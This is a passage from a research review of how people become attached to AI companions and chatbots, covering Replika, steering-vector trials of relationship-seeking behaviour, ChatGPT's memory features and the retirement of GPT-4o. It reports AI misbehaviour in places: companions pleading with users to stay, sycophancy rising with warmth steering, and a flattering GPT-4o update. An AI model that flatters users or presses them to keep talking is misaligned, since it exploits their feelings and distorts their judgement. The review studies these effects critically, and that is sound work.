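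Memory also strengthened some of these bonds. One participant felt that her companion genuinely cared because he would suddenly mention a small detail from days before. The Replika user became fonder of her companion as it learned about her. None of the requests for reassurance required a stored fact, although the companion that expressed worry about being left had to treat the user as someone who might leave.

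Six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the study, so people could leave. The researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships, and participants chose which conversations to share. The researchers would probably not have heard about a dull relationship that faded after two weeks.

### Separating reliance from harm

In November 2026, Nguyen, Li and colleagues published *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a taxonomy intended to distinguish ordinary reliance on a companion from harm. They count turning to a companion for emotional support as ordinary reliance. Reliance becomes overreliance when it grows compulsive or exclusive, or when the user gives up their own judgement. They classify bad outcomes that arise from the relationship separately, as relational harm.

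The taxonomy lists 14 behaviours related to overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. Nguyen and colleagues applied it to 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, after removing those that consisted only of role-play. Three to five people coded each history, and the team kept the labels that a majority supported. Before discussion, the coders' median agreement was 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

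At least one behaviour related to overreliance appeared in 72 of the histories (63%), and harm appeared in 12 (10.5%). At least 60 histories therefore contained signs of overreliance but no visible harm.

The 63% figure is less alarming than it looks. The most widespread behaviour, found in 58 histories, was treating the AI as a genuine companion. One person earned this label by asking a companion about its life as a spy. Sharing details of one's private life, the second most widespread, appeared in 35. People do both of these things in any friendship. Stronger signs were much rarer:

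| Behaviour | Histories, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 58 |
| Sharing private life | 35 |
| Depending on the AI for emotional support | 16 |
| Letting the AI settle emotional judgements | 13 |
| Claiming an exclusive bond | 5 |
| Saying there is no need to talk to others | 5 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 |

The count of harms also needs careful interpretation. The researchers write that attachment is not inherently a problem, but they use both "attachment" and "dependency" as harm labels, so some overlap between overreliance and harm follows from their definitions. One of the 12 harmful cases was mostly about a fictional break-up.

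However, chat histories can miss harm. If someone stops seeing friends, the transcript will show it only if they tell the companion. Many of the histories were also too short to show a habit forming. Among the 63 donors with usable dates, half had histories covering less than three hours.

A companion's warmth can make a user feel obligated even without a plea for attention. One user, whose companion played a romantic partner, said she felt guilty for not making enough time for it. She said this after it had expressed support and admiration, and she also credited it with having kept her alive. People often feel that they should repay kindness, so banning companions from begging users to stay would probably not remove all such guilt, though it would remove an obvious cause.

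A Replika user in the same study told the chatbot that his wife was cheating on him, and it responded by asking his name. He was distressed that it did not seem to be listening. Poor memory can also hurt people, particularly when they have just confided something painful.

### February 2023

On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. The authority later fined the company. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, although the order applied only to Italy.

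Companions that had returned sexual advances now replied, "let's change the subject". Luka had not warned users, and many did not know why their companion had changed or whether the change would last. Some users wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version. Sex and Psychology reported that long-time users found the restored feature tamer and less responsive than before.

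During those seven weeks, users could still open the app and talk to a companion. De Freitas and colleagues describe a change in how the companions responded, with no loss of stored memories. Unlike the interviewee whose AI had no record of them on a new phone, Replika users mainly lost the companion's familiar manner, especially its displays of desire and affection. Some people who had never paid for erotic role-play also said their companion's personality had changed, so the update seems to have affected more than sexual conversations.

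To measure the reaction, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from January and February 2023, written by 3,784 people in Replika communities on Reddit. Software classified the tone and emotion of each post. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive posts from about 24 to 60. The proportion of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. It had fallen by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022, and it fell by 4 points around a different update in June 2023, so neither the time of year nor updates in general explain the rise.

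Posts containing phrases that suggest mental distress, such as "I want to die", rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Mentions of refunds rose from 3 to 321.

The researchers also read 100 posts that the software had classified as sad. Only 65 expressed sadness explicitly. Sixty linked it to changes in the companion, and 40 to losing the companion altogether. Those 40 are the clearest evidence of identity discontinuity, because their writers still had a working app but felt that the individual they knew was gone.

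This comparison leaves little doubt that the update caused an outcry, but it tells us less about how distressed a typical user was. Posts per day quadrupled, and the researchers compared all posts before and after the update without following the same people. Upset users may have posted repeatedly, and some may have joined the discussion only because they were upset. The researchers say this part of their work cannot establish causation.

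### Is a colder companion the same companion?

In one survey, 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit rated their companion as closer, more supportive and more satisfying than a close friend, though less so than a close family member. In another, 120 users imagined that various things they cared about no longer existed. They expected to mourn Replika (64 out of 100) more than a favourite game character (55) or brand (47), but less than a pet (75). They expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app as at losing Replika, so the difference in mourning suggests something more than annoyance at losing a useful product.

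The answers describe imagined losses, and people often predict their own feelings badly. Replika's chief executive also helped the team post the second survey in the company's official communities, whose members are presumably fonder of the app than most users are.

The most useful experiment for separating memory from affection involved 320 users of various companion apps. Each imagined an update. For half of them, the companion became cold, rejected their attempts to spend time with it and lost interest in deep conversation, but otherwise thought and acted as before. For the rest, nothing changed. Within each half, some participants also read that they could return to the old version. The average scores for mourning, out of 100, were:

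| | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

Although nothing in the scenario suggested that the companion had forgotten anything, its coldness alone made people feel they had lost the original, and this feeling statistically accounted for much of their mourning. An option to return to the original companion reduced mourning, but not to the level for an unchanged companion. When the companion had not changed, the same offer slightly increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

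De Freitas and colleagues connect this with research on human identity. People judge whether someone is still the same person more by their moral character and personality than by their memories. Relatives of people with neurodegenerative diseases judge similarly. If this applies to companions, users may feel that a company has replaced their companion when it changes the companion's manner, even if it preserves every stored fact.

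The experiment had no group whose companion stayed affectionate but forgot everything about the user, so it cannot show that affection matters more than memory. Some of Chen and colleagues' interviewees likened memory deletion to a break-up, which suggests that forgetting would hurt too.

Technical improvements can also unsettle users. In another experiment, 302 users imagined either no change, a companion with better language skills, or one that could talk to thousands of people and was deeply in love with more than 600 of them. Mourning averaged 14 for no change, 21 for better language skills and 40 for the companion with other loves. Participants agreed that this last companion was technically more capable, but many felt that their relationship with it had suffered.

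How people explain a change may affect how much it hurts. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, summarises an MIT Media Lab paper on five online communities, including Replika's. Many users distinguished the companion they knew from the company and model behind it. Someone who thinks this way can believe that the companion survives an update and blame the company for the change. Someone who thinks the companion has rejected them may be hurt much more by the same change. Replika's blunt "let's change the subject" gave users no indication of whether the company or the companion was responsible. Luka could easily have published a plain notice saying what had changed and that the companion had not chosen it.

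### The users who were helped, and the users nobody asked

Many people have found Replika helpful. A quarter of the posts in Laestadius and colleagues' sample described positive experiences, even though the search terms favoured posts about distress. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which users reported feeling less lonely, and a study by Maples and colleagues in which users reported having fewer suicidal thoughts. Experiments have since tested the effect of companions on loneliness.

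*She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), based on a survey of 202 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT and interviews with 30, found that some people were deeply attached to a chatbot while denying that it had real human qualities. They valued its emotional responses, as well as its constant availability and endless patience, which no human can offer.

The same feature can both help and harm. Someone who can talk to a patient listener at three in the morning may get through a bad night, but may then stop calling friends even at hours when they would answer. One person can also experience both effects, like the woman who credited her companion with keeping her alive and felt guilty for neglecting it.

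None of these samples shows how often Replika helps or harms its users. De Freitas and colleagues put the number of active users at 2.5 million and analysed posts by 3,784 people, equal to about 0.15% of that number. People are also more likely to post on a forum during a crisis. Skjuve and colleagues, and later *My AI Friend* with 19 participants, interviewed only people who already considered Replika a friend. The forum studies probably overstate distress and the interviews probably overstate contentment, but averaging them would not produce an accurate figure, because both leave out people who used the app casually or quit in the first week.

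The direction of cause is also uncertain. Lonely or depressed people may be more likely to download a companion, so their distress would appear in the data even if the app had no effect on it or eased it. A user's own account is better evidence when it ties a feeling to a particular event, such as a plea at bedtime or a rebuff on 4 February, but it doesn't show how that user would have felt without Replika. To study that, researchers need to recruit people before they become attached and randomly assign them to use a companion or not.

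## Month-long randomised trials of chatbots

Several teams have recruited people who were not chosen for their attachment to a chatbot, assigned them at random to different versions of one, and followed them for up to a month, as Bickmore and Picard had done with Laura two decades earlier. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, a pair of trials with 3,534 British adults. The team varied the chatbot's warmth and its persistent memory independently, which none of the other teams did.

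### Adjusting warmth with a steering vector

Companies often set a chatbot's manner with written instructions, but a user can partly undo these by asking it to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues instead used a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one trait.

At each of its layers, a language model represents every token of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and some directions in this space of numbers correspond to recognisable traits. The team looked for the direction for relationship-seeking, which means acting as if the model wants a personal bond with the user. They had three language models write thousands of test cases, each with two possible replies to the same message. One reply avoided a bond and the other sought one, for example by joking, simulating emotion, claiming life experience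 or showing an investment in the relationship.

They then trained a vector $v$ so that adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. Let $A_L(q)$ be the activations at layer $L$ for a message $q$. The vector changes the log-probability of a reply $r$ by

$$\Delta_d(r) = \log \frac{\pi(r \mid A_L(q) + dv)}{\pi(r \mid A_L(q))}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the rest of the model gives to the reply, and $d$ is 1 or −1, picked at random. Training looks for the $v$ that minimises

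$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(d\beta\,[\Delta_d(r_T) - \Delta_d(r_O)]\big)\right]$$

$r_T$ is the relationship-seeking reply and $r_O$ is the opposite one. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ (set at 0.1) controls how far the steered model may depart from the original. When $d = 1$, the result improves if adding $v$ makes $r_T$ more likely relative to $r_O$. When $d = -1$, it improves if subtracting $v$ does the reverse.

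To use the vector, the researchers add a chosen multiple of it, $\lambda$, to the activations while the model writes:

$$A_L \rightarrow A_L + \lambda v$$

Suppose a layer had only three activations, (2, 1, −1), and the vector was (0.4, −0.2, 0). A dose of 0.5 would change the activations to (2.2, 0.9, −1), and a dose of −1 would change them to (1.6, 1.2, −1). The real lists have thousands of numbers. The team applied the vector at layer 31 of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, at doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A dose of 0 leaves the model unchanged.

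In a calibration study, 297 people rated the model as steadily more relationship-seeking as the steering dose rose, with little loss of coherence. The steering was also hard to undo. When simulated users asked for a different manner, models steered at ±1.5 moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while models given only written instructions dropped by about four points when users asked them to be less friendly. The unsteered model changed just as easily, so the main comparisons were between the two positive doses and the two negative ones.

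The vector changed the AI's humour, claims of lived experience and how much it said about itself, as well as the feeling it displayed. On a separate benchmark, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. Participants who grew fond of a warm version may have been responding to its simulated emotion, its jokes or its readiness to agree with them.

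### Liking and wanting

In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment determined the dose, whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations, and whether the person discussed emotional and personal topics or debated UK policy. There were 20 combinations, with about 100 people in each. Only about a tenth of participants dropped out. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions. People were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the trials are weaker than comparisons within either one.

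The researchers tested an idea from addiction research, that people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They measured liking by asking participants after each conversation to rate how engaging and likeable the AI was, from 0 to 100. Their main measure of wanting was a weekly rating of the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

Over the month, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones by 7.4 points (95% interval 5.4 to 9.5) and more likeable by 5.4 points, but no more helpful. The gap in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. This was partly a novelty effect, as ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell slightly with each session, and partly because people gradually found the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging.

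People who used the warm versions were 6 points sadder at the end of the week. They also felt better understood (by 10 points), and were slightly more reliant on the AI and more comfortable telling it personal things (by 2 to 3 points each). They were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later.

This is good evidence that a warmer manner increases attachment. The evidence that wanting grew as liking fell is weaker. Sadness rose over the month, and rose faster with warmer versions, but Kirk and colleagues say the increase was driven by the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. People may have been reacting to the ending rather than becoming more attached each week.

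The same problem affects the paper's most alarming figure, that 23% of participants liked the AI less over time while wanting it more. The researchers call this a sign that dependency may be forming. They estimate that one more person in every 20 showed the pattern with a warm version than with a cold one. The difference rose to one in every 12 when they compared warm versions that discussed emotional topics with cold versions that debated politics. But they counted any fall in liking and any rise in wanting, however slight. Someone who tires of a television series but is still sorry when it ends would also fit the pattern. The researchers did not ask whether people had tried to cut down and failed, so the trial does not establish dependence.

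At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and leaving at once. After a month of conversations, 44% stayed to say goodbye, compared with 28% of those who had talked to it only once. The rates for warm and cold versions did not differ reliably overall, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Kirk and colleagues suspect these people were curious about how such a formal system would respond. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

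### A moderate dose had the largest effect

Attachment did not keep rising with the dose. It was highest at 0.5 and lower at 1, as were engagement and interest in future companionship. The researchers described this with a curve of the form

$$f(\lambda) = b_1\lambda + b_2\lambda^2 + b_3\lambda^3$$

in which $b_1$ is positive and the other two are negative. With invented values of 6, −3 and −3, the result is −6 at the coldest dose, 0 for the unsteered model, 1.9 at a dose of 0.5 and 0 again at a dose of 1. The squared and cubed terms hardly matter for small doses but cancel out the first term at the top of the range. Since the trial tested nothing between 0.5 and 1, or between 0 and 0.5, the true peak could be some way from 0.5.

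Kirk and colleagues suggest that intense displays of emotion and claims of human experience put people off because people do not expect these from a machine. People reacted similarly to the pleading goodbyes described in the previous section, which kept them chatting but made many want to quit the app.

The curve complicates any rule about displayed feeling, because users might become more attached to a gushing companion if a company toned it down from a relationship-seeking dose of 1 to 0.5. The team scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become more relationship-seeking over time. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to a dose of about 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already close to the range with the largest effects.

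### No lasting effect on health

Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into an emotional health score and a social health score, and reported differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores typically vary. Relationship-seeking AI changed emotional health by −0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.10 to 0.06) and social health by 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13).

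Those intervals rule out all but small average effects over four weeks, but serious harm to a few people would not show in an average over about 2,000. The warm versions improved mood immediately after a conversation by 2.9 points more than the cold ones, but this benefit also faded over the month.

People who talked about their feelings and personal lives ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (−0.09 standard deviations, interval −0.17 to −0.02). The group that talked about feelings was no worse off than people in the single-session trial, while the policy group was somewhat better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore think emotional conversations did no direct damage but took up time that people could have spent on something better for them. This interpretation depends on the comparison between the two trials, which is weaker than the comparison between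 topics.

Warmth had its largest effects on what people thought the AI was. On a scale from tool to friend, the warm versions scored 14 points closer to friend, although the average user still saw the AI as more of a tool. They also made AI in general seem more conscious, by 11 points, and raised people's belief that it really is conscious by 5 points.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial of similar length with ChatGPT. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, along with an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use. They recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the study.

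Each participant used one of three versions of the chatbot and had one of three kinds of conversation, both assigned at random, which made nine groups. The versions were text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, and an engaging voice that was more expressive in tone and content. For personal conversations, participants received daily prompts such as a request to reflect on a treasured memory. For non-personal conversations, the prompts covered subjects such as budgeting. In the third kind, participants could talk about anything.

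The team measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences. The assigned conditions had no significant effects on any of these, according to the revised abstract of the trial's main paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

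The first version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was more positive about voice. It reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. That comparison loses some of the benefit of randomisation, because the type of chatbot people were assigned also affected how long they used it. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Matching people at six minutes a day therefore compares unusually keen text users with average users of the engaging voice.

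The comparison between the two voices is the trial's best test of how expressed feeling affects users. The engaging voice showed more signs of emotion than the neutral one, but Phang and colleagues found no clear sign that users became more emotional in return. Text is a poor low-emotion control because the text version produced more signs of emotion than either voice.

The null result is not strong evidence that expressive chatbots are harmless. Participants averaged only 1.45 out of 5 for emotional dependence after the first week, and most used the chatbot for little longer than the required five minutes. The team first measured dependence at the end of that week, so it would have missed any earlier effect. More than 60% of recruits did not complete the study, and those who became bored or uncomfortable may have been among the first to leave.

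### Heavy use and dependence

Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers took account of their earlier scores. This is a correlation rather than an experimental result, because the researchers did not assign anyone to be a heavy user.

As with Replika, the direction of cause is uncertain. People who began the study with less social contact used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and something else, such as a break-up in the second week, might increase both chatbot use and loneliness. Heavier use was only modestly linked to a decline in social contact (a correlation of −0.22), accounting for about 5% of the variation.

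The trial allows a rough check of whether extra use causes dependence. People randomly assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for almost two minutes a day longer than text users. If extra use strongly caused dependence, the engaging-voice group should have ended up more dependent, but the groups did not differ significantly. However, two minutes is a small increase, and the voice could have offset its effect by reducing dependence in some other way.

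Phang and colleagues used software to look for emotional cues in ordinary users' ChatGPT conversations. Most kinds of cue were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. That difference did not clearly appear in the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random. The difference among ordinary users is probably due to self-selection, with people who want an emotional conversation choosing voice.

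These data also show why averages can mislead. Most of the about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode rarely or never showed a given emotional cue. The cues appeared regularly among the top tenth of users, and in more than half of conversations for a few people. If a chatbot mainly harms people in that group, a trial with around 100 people per condition might include only a handful of them.

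Longer studies have not settled whether chatbot use comes before loneliness or loneliness comes first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, the researchers instead found that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. The study did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, so neither result shows cause and effect.

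### What users bring with them

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who already used AI heavily reported sadness 11 points higher at the end of each week than people who had rarely or never used it. This gap was not reliably larger for people who discussed their feelings with a warm version of the chatbot than for everyone else. Some users seem more inclined than others to become attached to any chatbot.

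A smaller study had similar results. For *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions, then asked 110 of them to talk to a generic chatbot, called Study Bot, once a week for four weeks. Participants saw Study Bot quite differently from their own companions at first, but by the third week their views of the two had begun to converge. Their opinions of their own companions strongly predicted what they came to think of Study Bot.

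Three short conversations can't have given Study Bot nearly as much shared history as people had with their own companions. Hwang and colleagues therefore think researchers could use a generic bot to study companionship without data from the companies. The result may also mean that users bring much of the relationship themselves, as a habit of treating chatbots in a certain way. But people who tend to give high ratings will give them to both bots, which could also explain the result. Similar ratings for agency or engagement do not mean that a person would grieve equally for both bots, so they do not show that one companion can easily replace another.

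Everyone in the study used the same bot, so the study cannot separate the effects of displayed feeling from those of memory. A companion's perceived agency, meaning how capable it seemed of thinking, planning and acting, was one of the factors most closely linked to its psychological impact. Hwang and colleagues define agency to include both memory and the ability to recognise emotions.

### Relief from loneliness

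The clearest evidence of benefit comes from shorter experiments. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured how lonely people felt before and after a single session. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People underestimated how much it would help. In a week-long experiment, a companion also consistently reduced loneliness.

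De Freitas and colleagues also tested why this happened by comparing a caring companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a chatbot that could do only basic tasks. The benefit depended partly on how well the chatbot conversed, but more on whether people felt heard, meaning that they felt the chatbot understood them and responded with attention, empathy and respect.

This is better evidence about expressed feeling than either month-long trial provides, because the researchers varied empathy and measured an immediate response. However, it concerns warmth towards the user, not displays of need. The explanation is also less certain than the effect, because the researchers could not control whether people felt heard by the chatbot they were assigned.

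The relief may not last long. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of the research, describes the effect as temporary without longer use, and greatest for the loneliest people. Hermann, a marketing professor quoted by Schoenberger in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, also says the experiments showed "momentary relief from loneliness".

### How benefit and dependence can both appear

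These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared different things over different periods:

| Chatbot and duration | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI companion, one session | A person, YouTube or doing nothing | Less lonely straight afterwards, about as much as with a person |
| AI companion, one week | A control group | Less lonely during the week |
| Replika, three weeks | Word games | The games were more habit-forming |
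| ChatGPT, 28 days | Other voices and topics | No significant differences |
| Steered chatbot, four weeks | Colder versions of it | More attachment, no difference in health |

A user might rate her loneliness at 60 out of 100 before each evening's chat and 50 after it, but be back at 60 by the next evening. Researchers who measured her loneliness before and after each chat would find a 10-point benefit every time. If they measured it only on the first and last afternoons of the month, they would find no benefit. If they asked how sad she would be to lose the chats, they might find that she had become attached to them, since the chats reliably improve her evening. All three results would be correct, but none would show whether she had become dependent.

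In the OpenAI and MIT trial, loneliness fell slightly across all the groups, but every group used ChatGPT, so the change of season could have caused the drop. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* avoided this problem by including a control group that didn't use a chatbot.

That 2025 trial assigned people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for three weeks. De Freitas's review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reports that the trial had 183 participants and that, four weeks after it ended, the games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is evidence against the idea that companions are unusually addictive for people who had not sought one out, though a habit is not the same as an emotional bond.

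### The trial that varied memory

Only Kirk and colleagues randomised memory on its own. For half of their participants, another language model summarised each conversation, including facts about the user, the user's preferences and emotions, the chatbot's advice, and anything the chatbot had said about its own identity, such as a name. The software added these summaries to the chatbot's instructions, with a direction to use them. For the other half, the chatbot started each day with no record of previous days' conversations.

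Participants noticed the difference. The figure for whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations was 83.6% with memory and 33.0% without. Memory did not make the AI reliably more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. It did make the AI seem slightly more like a friend (by 3 points) and more conscious (by 4.5 points). Some signs of a better relationship appeared over time, but most measures showed no effect.

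In this trial, warmth affected attachment much more than memory did. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because manner changed a lot, from distinctly cold to distinctly warm, while memory was simply switched on. Warmth also gave people some of the impression of being remembered. They thought the relationship-seeking versions remembered more about them, by 9 points, even when those versions had no memory, much like the children who felt remembered by a mathematics tutor that had stored nothing about them.

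Memory also had little chance to matter. Participants had twenty conversations of up to ten minutes each, less than three and a half hours in total. They chose each day's subject from a list, so they had less reason to return to the previous day's worries. Half of them were debating policy, and a chatbot that remembers someone's opinion on NHS reform is unlikely to inspire the same feelings as one that asks about their sister in hospital.

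The other experiments did not separately estimate memory's effect. ChatGPT's memory was available in every group of the OpenAI and MIT trial, and Phang and colleagues write that they would like to require some users to personalise the chatbot and forbid others to. De Freitas and colleagues used a companion that, according to Sasin, kept the last 40 messages, but their comparisons concerned empathy and conversational skill.

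No trial gave people a companion that remembered them and then erased its memory without changing its manner. Memory may add little to the appeal of a new chatbot, but losing it may still matter a great deal to someone who has used the chatbot for a year.

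## ChatGPT: memory in a general assistant and the loss of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default language model for more than a year, with GPT-5. The new model replied in a different manner but could still draw on what ChatGPT had stored about each user. Thousands of people protested, and some wrote that they were grieving. Unlike Replika, ChatGPT is a general assistant, offered for many tasks and not mainly for companionship, so many of these people probably never set out to find a companion.

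### From a list of facts to a picture of the user

OpenAI began testing memory with a small group of users in February 2024. Its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a user who mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish and later asks for help with her birthday card. ChatGPT kept such facts as separate entries, called saved memories, which users could read and delete. Free users got the feature that September.

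ChatGPT wrote saved memories only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as an instruction to remember a trip in July. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of the system, compares this to talking to someone who "took a few notes" and forgot everything else. The entries also went out of date, like the robot tutor's record of a child's favourite animal.

On 10 April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a subscriber's past conversations as well. In June, free users got a lighter version that drew on recent conversations. A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" combines information from old chats into a summary that ChatGPT uses in later ones, so users no longer have to ask it to store a fact.

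A rebuilt version of ChatGPT's memory began to reach paying users in the United States on 4 June 2026, according to the technology site Thurrott. It revises memories as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". If a user mentioned in March that her sister Maya was in hospital, by autumn the memory might record that Maya had been ill in the spring.

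OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT recalls useful facts, follows preferences and takes account of passing dates. None of these tests measures whether users become more attached to it. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), a commentary by a psychiatrist and a co-author, argues that better memory will deepen emotional dependence, but offers no data to support this.

### What users can see and delete

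By late 2026, ChatGPT's memory could draw on past chats, saved memories, a user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes a summary that users can read and correct, though it can leave out details. ChatGPT may also list the chats or files that contributed to a reply, but this list may be incomplete.

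The controls differ in what they remove:

| Action | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Choose "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the matter less | The original chat, file or email |
| Delete a chat | The conversation goes | Any saved memory made from it |
| Delete a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that entry | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Turn off use of chat history | OpenAI schedules what it derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and any saved memories |
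| Choose "Delete and turn off memory" | The information in the summary goes, and memory stops | Past chats |
| Use a temporary chat | ChatGPT creates no new memories | Existing memories, which it may use unless the user chooses otherwise |

A user who wants ChatGPT to forget Maya's illness may therefore have to delete a saved memory and the original chat, then check the summary, her files and connected apps. This is an everyday version of the deletion problem that Ohrimenko demonstrated. "Don't mention this again" may suit someone who finds a reminder painful but wants to keep the conversation.

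OpenAI allows limited use of earlier context in rare, high-risk situations even when memory is off. The company has also described safety summaries, which help ChatGPT notice a danger that becomes clear only over time. These summaries currently cover self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance.

### Coming for a task and staying to talk

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that emotional support from AI typically begins as a by-product of a task. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT to help draft an apology may end up writing about guilt, and the reply may offer comfort as well as better wording. They also argue that this support is path-dependent, meaning that a good experience makes people more likely to turn to AI next time and less likely to turn to a person.

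Shi and colleagues' evidence for the by-product claim is indirect. They cite an American survey in which about 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports that about 3% of interactions with assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude involve such support. These figures show that people often seek support from general assistants, but not why they had opened the program. They also cite an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not been looking for one. That analysis leaves out people who used an assistant for tasks such as writing an email and never grew attached to it.

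The OpenAI and MIT trial provides better evidence for path dependence. At the start and end of the 28 days, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal matters with a person or an AI. In the group assigned to personal conversations, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. In the group that could talk about anything, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed in the group assigned to non-personal topics.

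Since the researchers assigned topics at random, this is reasonable evidence that personal conversations with ChatGPT shift people's stated preferences. But the personal group received daily prompts to discuss their lives, so they didn't come to these conversations on their own. They may also have rated AI higher simply because they had learned it was good at such conversations. The assigned topics had no significant effect on how much time people spent with others.

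The rest of the argument is conjecture. Shi and colleagues suggest that AI has a stronger pull than a human confidant because it is always available, and that commercial incentives and memory strengthen that pull. They propose capping memory across sessions in emotionally supportive conversations. But the trial did not vary memory. Kirk and colleagues did vary it, and found that it had little effect over a month.

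### The withdrawal, the return and the retirement

The trial's participants had been talking to GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. The model was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). In April 2025, well before it withdrew the model, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o overly flattering.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. At the launch, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that the reversal applied only to paying subscribers.

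Even subscribers did not get GPT-4o back for every conversation. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth might therefore lose it in the conversations where they most wanted it.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". Since then, the company said, it had improved the personality of its newer models and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the models were. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and it wanted to concentrate on the models most people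 used.

The 0.1% figure probably understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it, because it may include users on free accounts, who no longer had the option. It could also represent a lot of people, at 100,000 for every 100 million users.

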